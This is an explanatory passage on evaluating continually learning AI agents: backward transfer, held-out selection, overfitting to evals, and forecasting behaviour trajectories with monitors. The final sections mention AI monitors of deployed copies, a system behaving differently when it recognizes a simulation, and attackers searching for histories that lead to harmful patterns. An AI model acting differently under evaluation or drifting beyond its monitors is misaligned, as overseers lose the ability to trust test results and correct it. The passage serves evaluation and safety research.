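Negative backward transfer means the system has forgotten something, but a system that learned a task badly has little to forget. One that falls from 90% to 80% has a backward transfer of −10 points, while one that rises from 50% to 60% has +10, even though the first is far better. Li and colleagues found this problem in practice, where relative improvement and final error favoured different methods. Evaluators should therefore report the final scores alongside the change.

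### When the test steers the learning

A self-written test causes another problem if the system learns from the results, because the items it chooses affect both what it practises and how it measures its progress.

Suppose a shop's assistant tests itself every night on 100 questions it writes, 80 about refunds and 20 about deliveries, and learns from its mistakes. After a month, its accuracy has risen from 60% to 90% on refunds and fallen from 70% to 50% on deliveries. Its score on its own test has risen from 62% to 82%. But if 80% of customers' questions are about deliveries and the rest are about refunds, its accuracy for customers has fallen from 68% to 58%.

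Even a good test can lose its value if models overfit to it. In jbarnes850's *Rethinking Evaluation for Agents That Never Stop Learning*, the researcher Stephanie Chan warns that this may happen when developers run a test repeatedly, especially if "the eval becomes part of the learning signal". Proposer-solver training deliberately makes the test part of that signal, so the resulting scores can't show how well the system does elsewhere.

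Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, studied an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own instructions after practising on a set of tasks. When they selected the instructions by results on the practice tasks, the agent scored 100% on those tasks but only about 67% on a separate test.

Their remedy is to divide the tasks into three sets. The agent practises on the first set, and new instructions replace the current best version only if they do better on the second. If none do, the agent keeps its original instructions. The third set, the held-out test, is not used for learning or selection, so it gives an unbiased estimate of performance on similar tasks.

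The second set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to help. The chance that at least one appears to help is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. *PACE* (2026) proposes a statistical check that limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one change. The limit doesn't cover the whole run, so mistakes can still build up, and only the third set can reveal them.

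Held-out tests can also show whether a system has learned a general lesson or only repaired particular failures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, gave agents tasks that the underlying model had failed three times. The agents learned only from their failures and received no feedback on what had gone wrong. They later solved some of the same tasks but rarely made lasting gains on a fixed set of new ones, even after 800 practice tasks. A test that the agents built from their own past failures would have shown progress.

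The researchers then removed every lesson that people judged incorrect. In four of five cases, the agent still did no better on the held-out tasks than with no lessons. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult conditions, and agents that could learn from their successes improved more on new tasks.

A useful held-out test must be related to the practice tasks without repeating them. *GDPevo* (2026) gives agents five practice tasks and five test tasks from the same simulated business. Both sets depend on the same company rules, but the test combines them in new ways and uses different facts. An agent could reuse a template if the tasks were nearly identical, while a lack of improvement on unrelated tasks would not show whether it can learn.

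The test must also leave the system unchanged. An evaluator can copy the system, turn off lasting updates in the copy, test it and then delete it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) does something similar by freezing an agent's memories and skills at successive checkpoints. It tests whether the agent can handle new tasks, remember old ones after unrelated learning, and revise a rule when the evidence changes. The graders and their instructions should stay the same across checkpoints.

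*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) says that a held-out set must represent the situation at the time it is used. Evaluators therefore need fresh items as conditions change, and again face the problem of comparing scores from different tests. Frozen copies of older systems can serve as anchors between tests, but the changing system can't. jbarnes850 considers it an open question whether scores can be linked at all for systems that keep changing.

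### Evaluating whole trajectories

Testing every version of a system that learns separately for each user would take too many resources. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the system's trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change with experience. The goals are to map the kinds of behaviour a system could develop and how likely each is, and to forecast how a particular copy will change.

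For the first goal, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories before release. Some histories would follow a script, some would use simulated users who react to the system, and in others the system would choose its next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and test what each copy can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it agrees to harmful requests.

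These runs would also supply data for the second goal. Each checkpoint gives a record of the system's state, the experiences that followed and the resulting behaviour. Developers could use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. The monitor would have to report how uncertain its predictions are and warn when a copy was becoming hard to predict.

EdgeBench offers some encouragement. It describes the average best score after $t$ hours with the curve

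$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the estimated ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half of it, and $\beta$ controls how steep the rise is. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the averages for the remaining 5.5 hours to within about 1 point for all five models. But single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, which averaging over 134 tasks smoothed out. A monitor for one user's assistant has to predict a single trajectory, and harmful tendencies may be harder to predict than task scores.

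Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt whether forecasting will always be possible. Their first concern is chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. If a difference between two copies of a system doubles with every session, it is about 1,000 times as large after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state twice as accurately then extends a forecast by only one session. Testers can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging copies, but they cannot rule it out, however many runs they complete without seeing divergence.

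They also worry that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour. All the simulated copies might settle into a harmless pattern, while a rare user history leads to a different one. If one user in 10,000 has such a history, 500 realistic simulations have a 95% chance of missing it, but a product with a million users would have about 100 affected copies. An attacker could search for that history. A system might also behave differently if it recognized that it was in a simulation.

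Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend studying how often these problems occur, starting with today's systems. They also suggest designs that reduce the need for forecasting. A developer could limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause its learning and restore an earlier version when a monitor can no longer track it. Restoring a version that evaluators have tested makes the old scores relevant again, but the user loses whatever the system learned after that version was saved.
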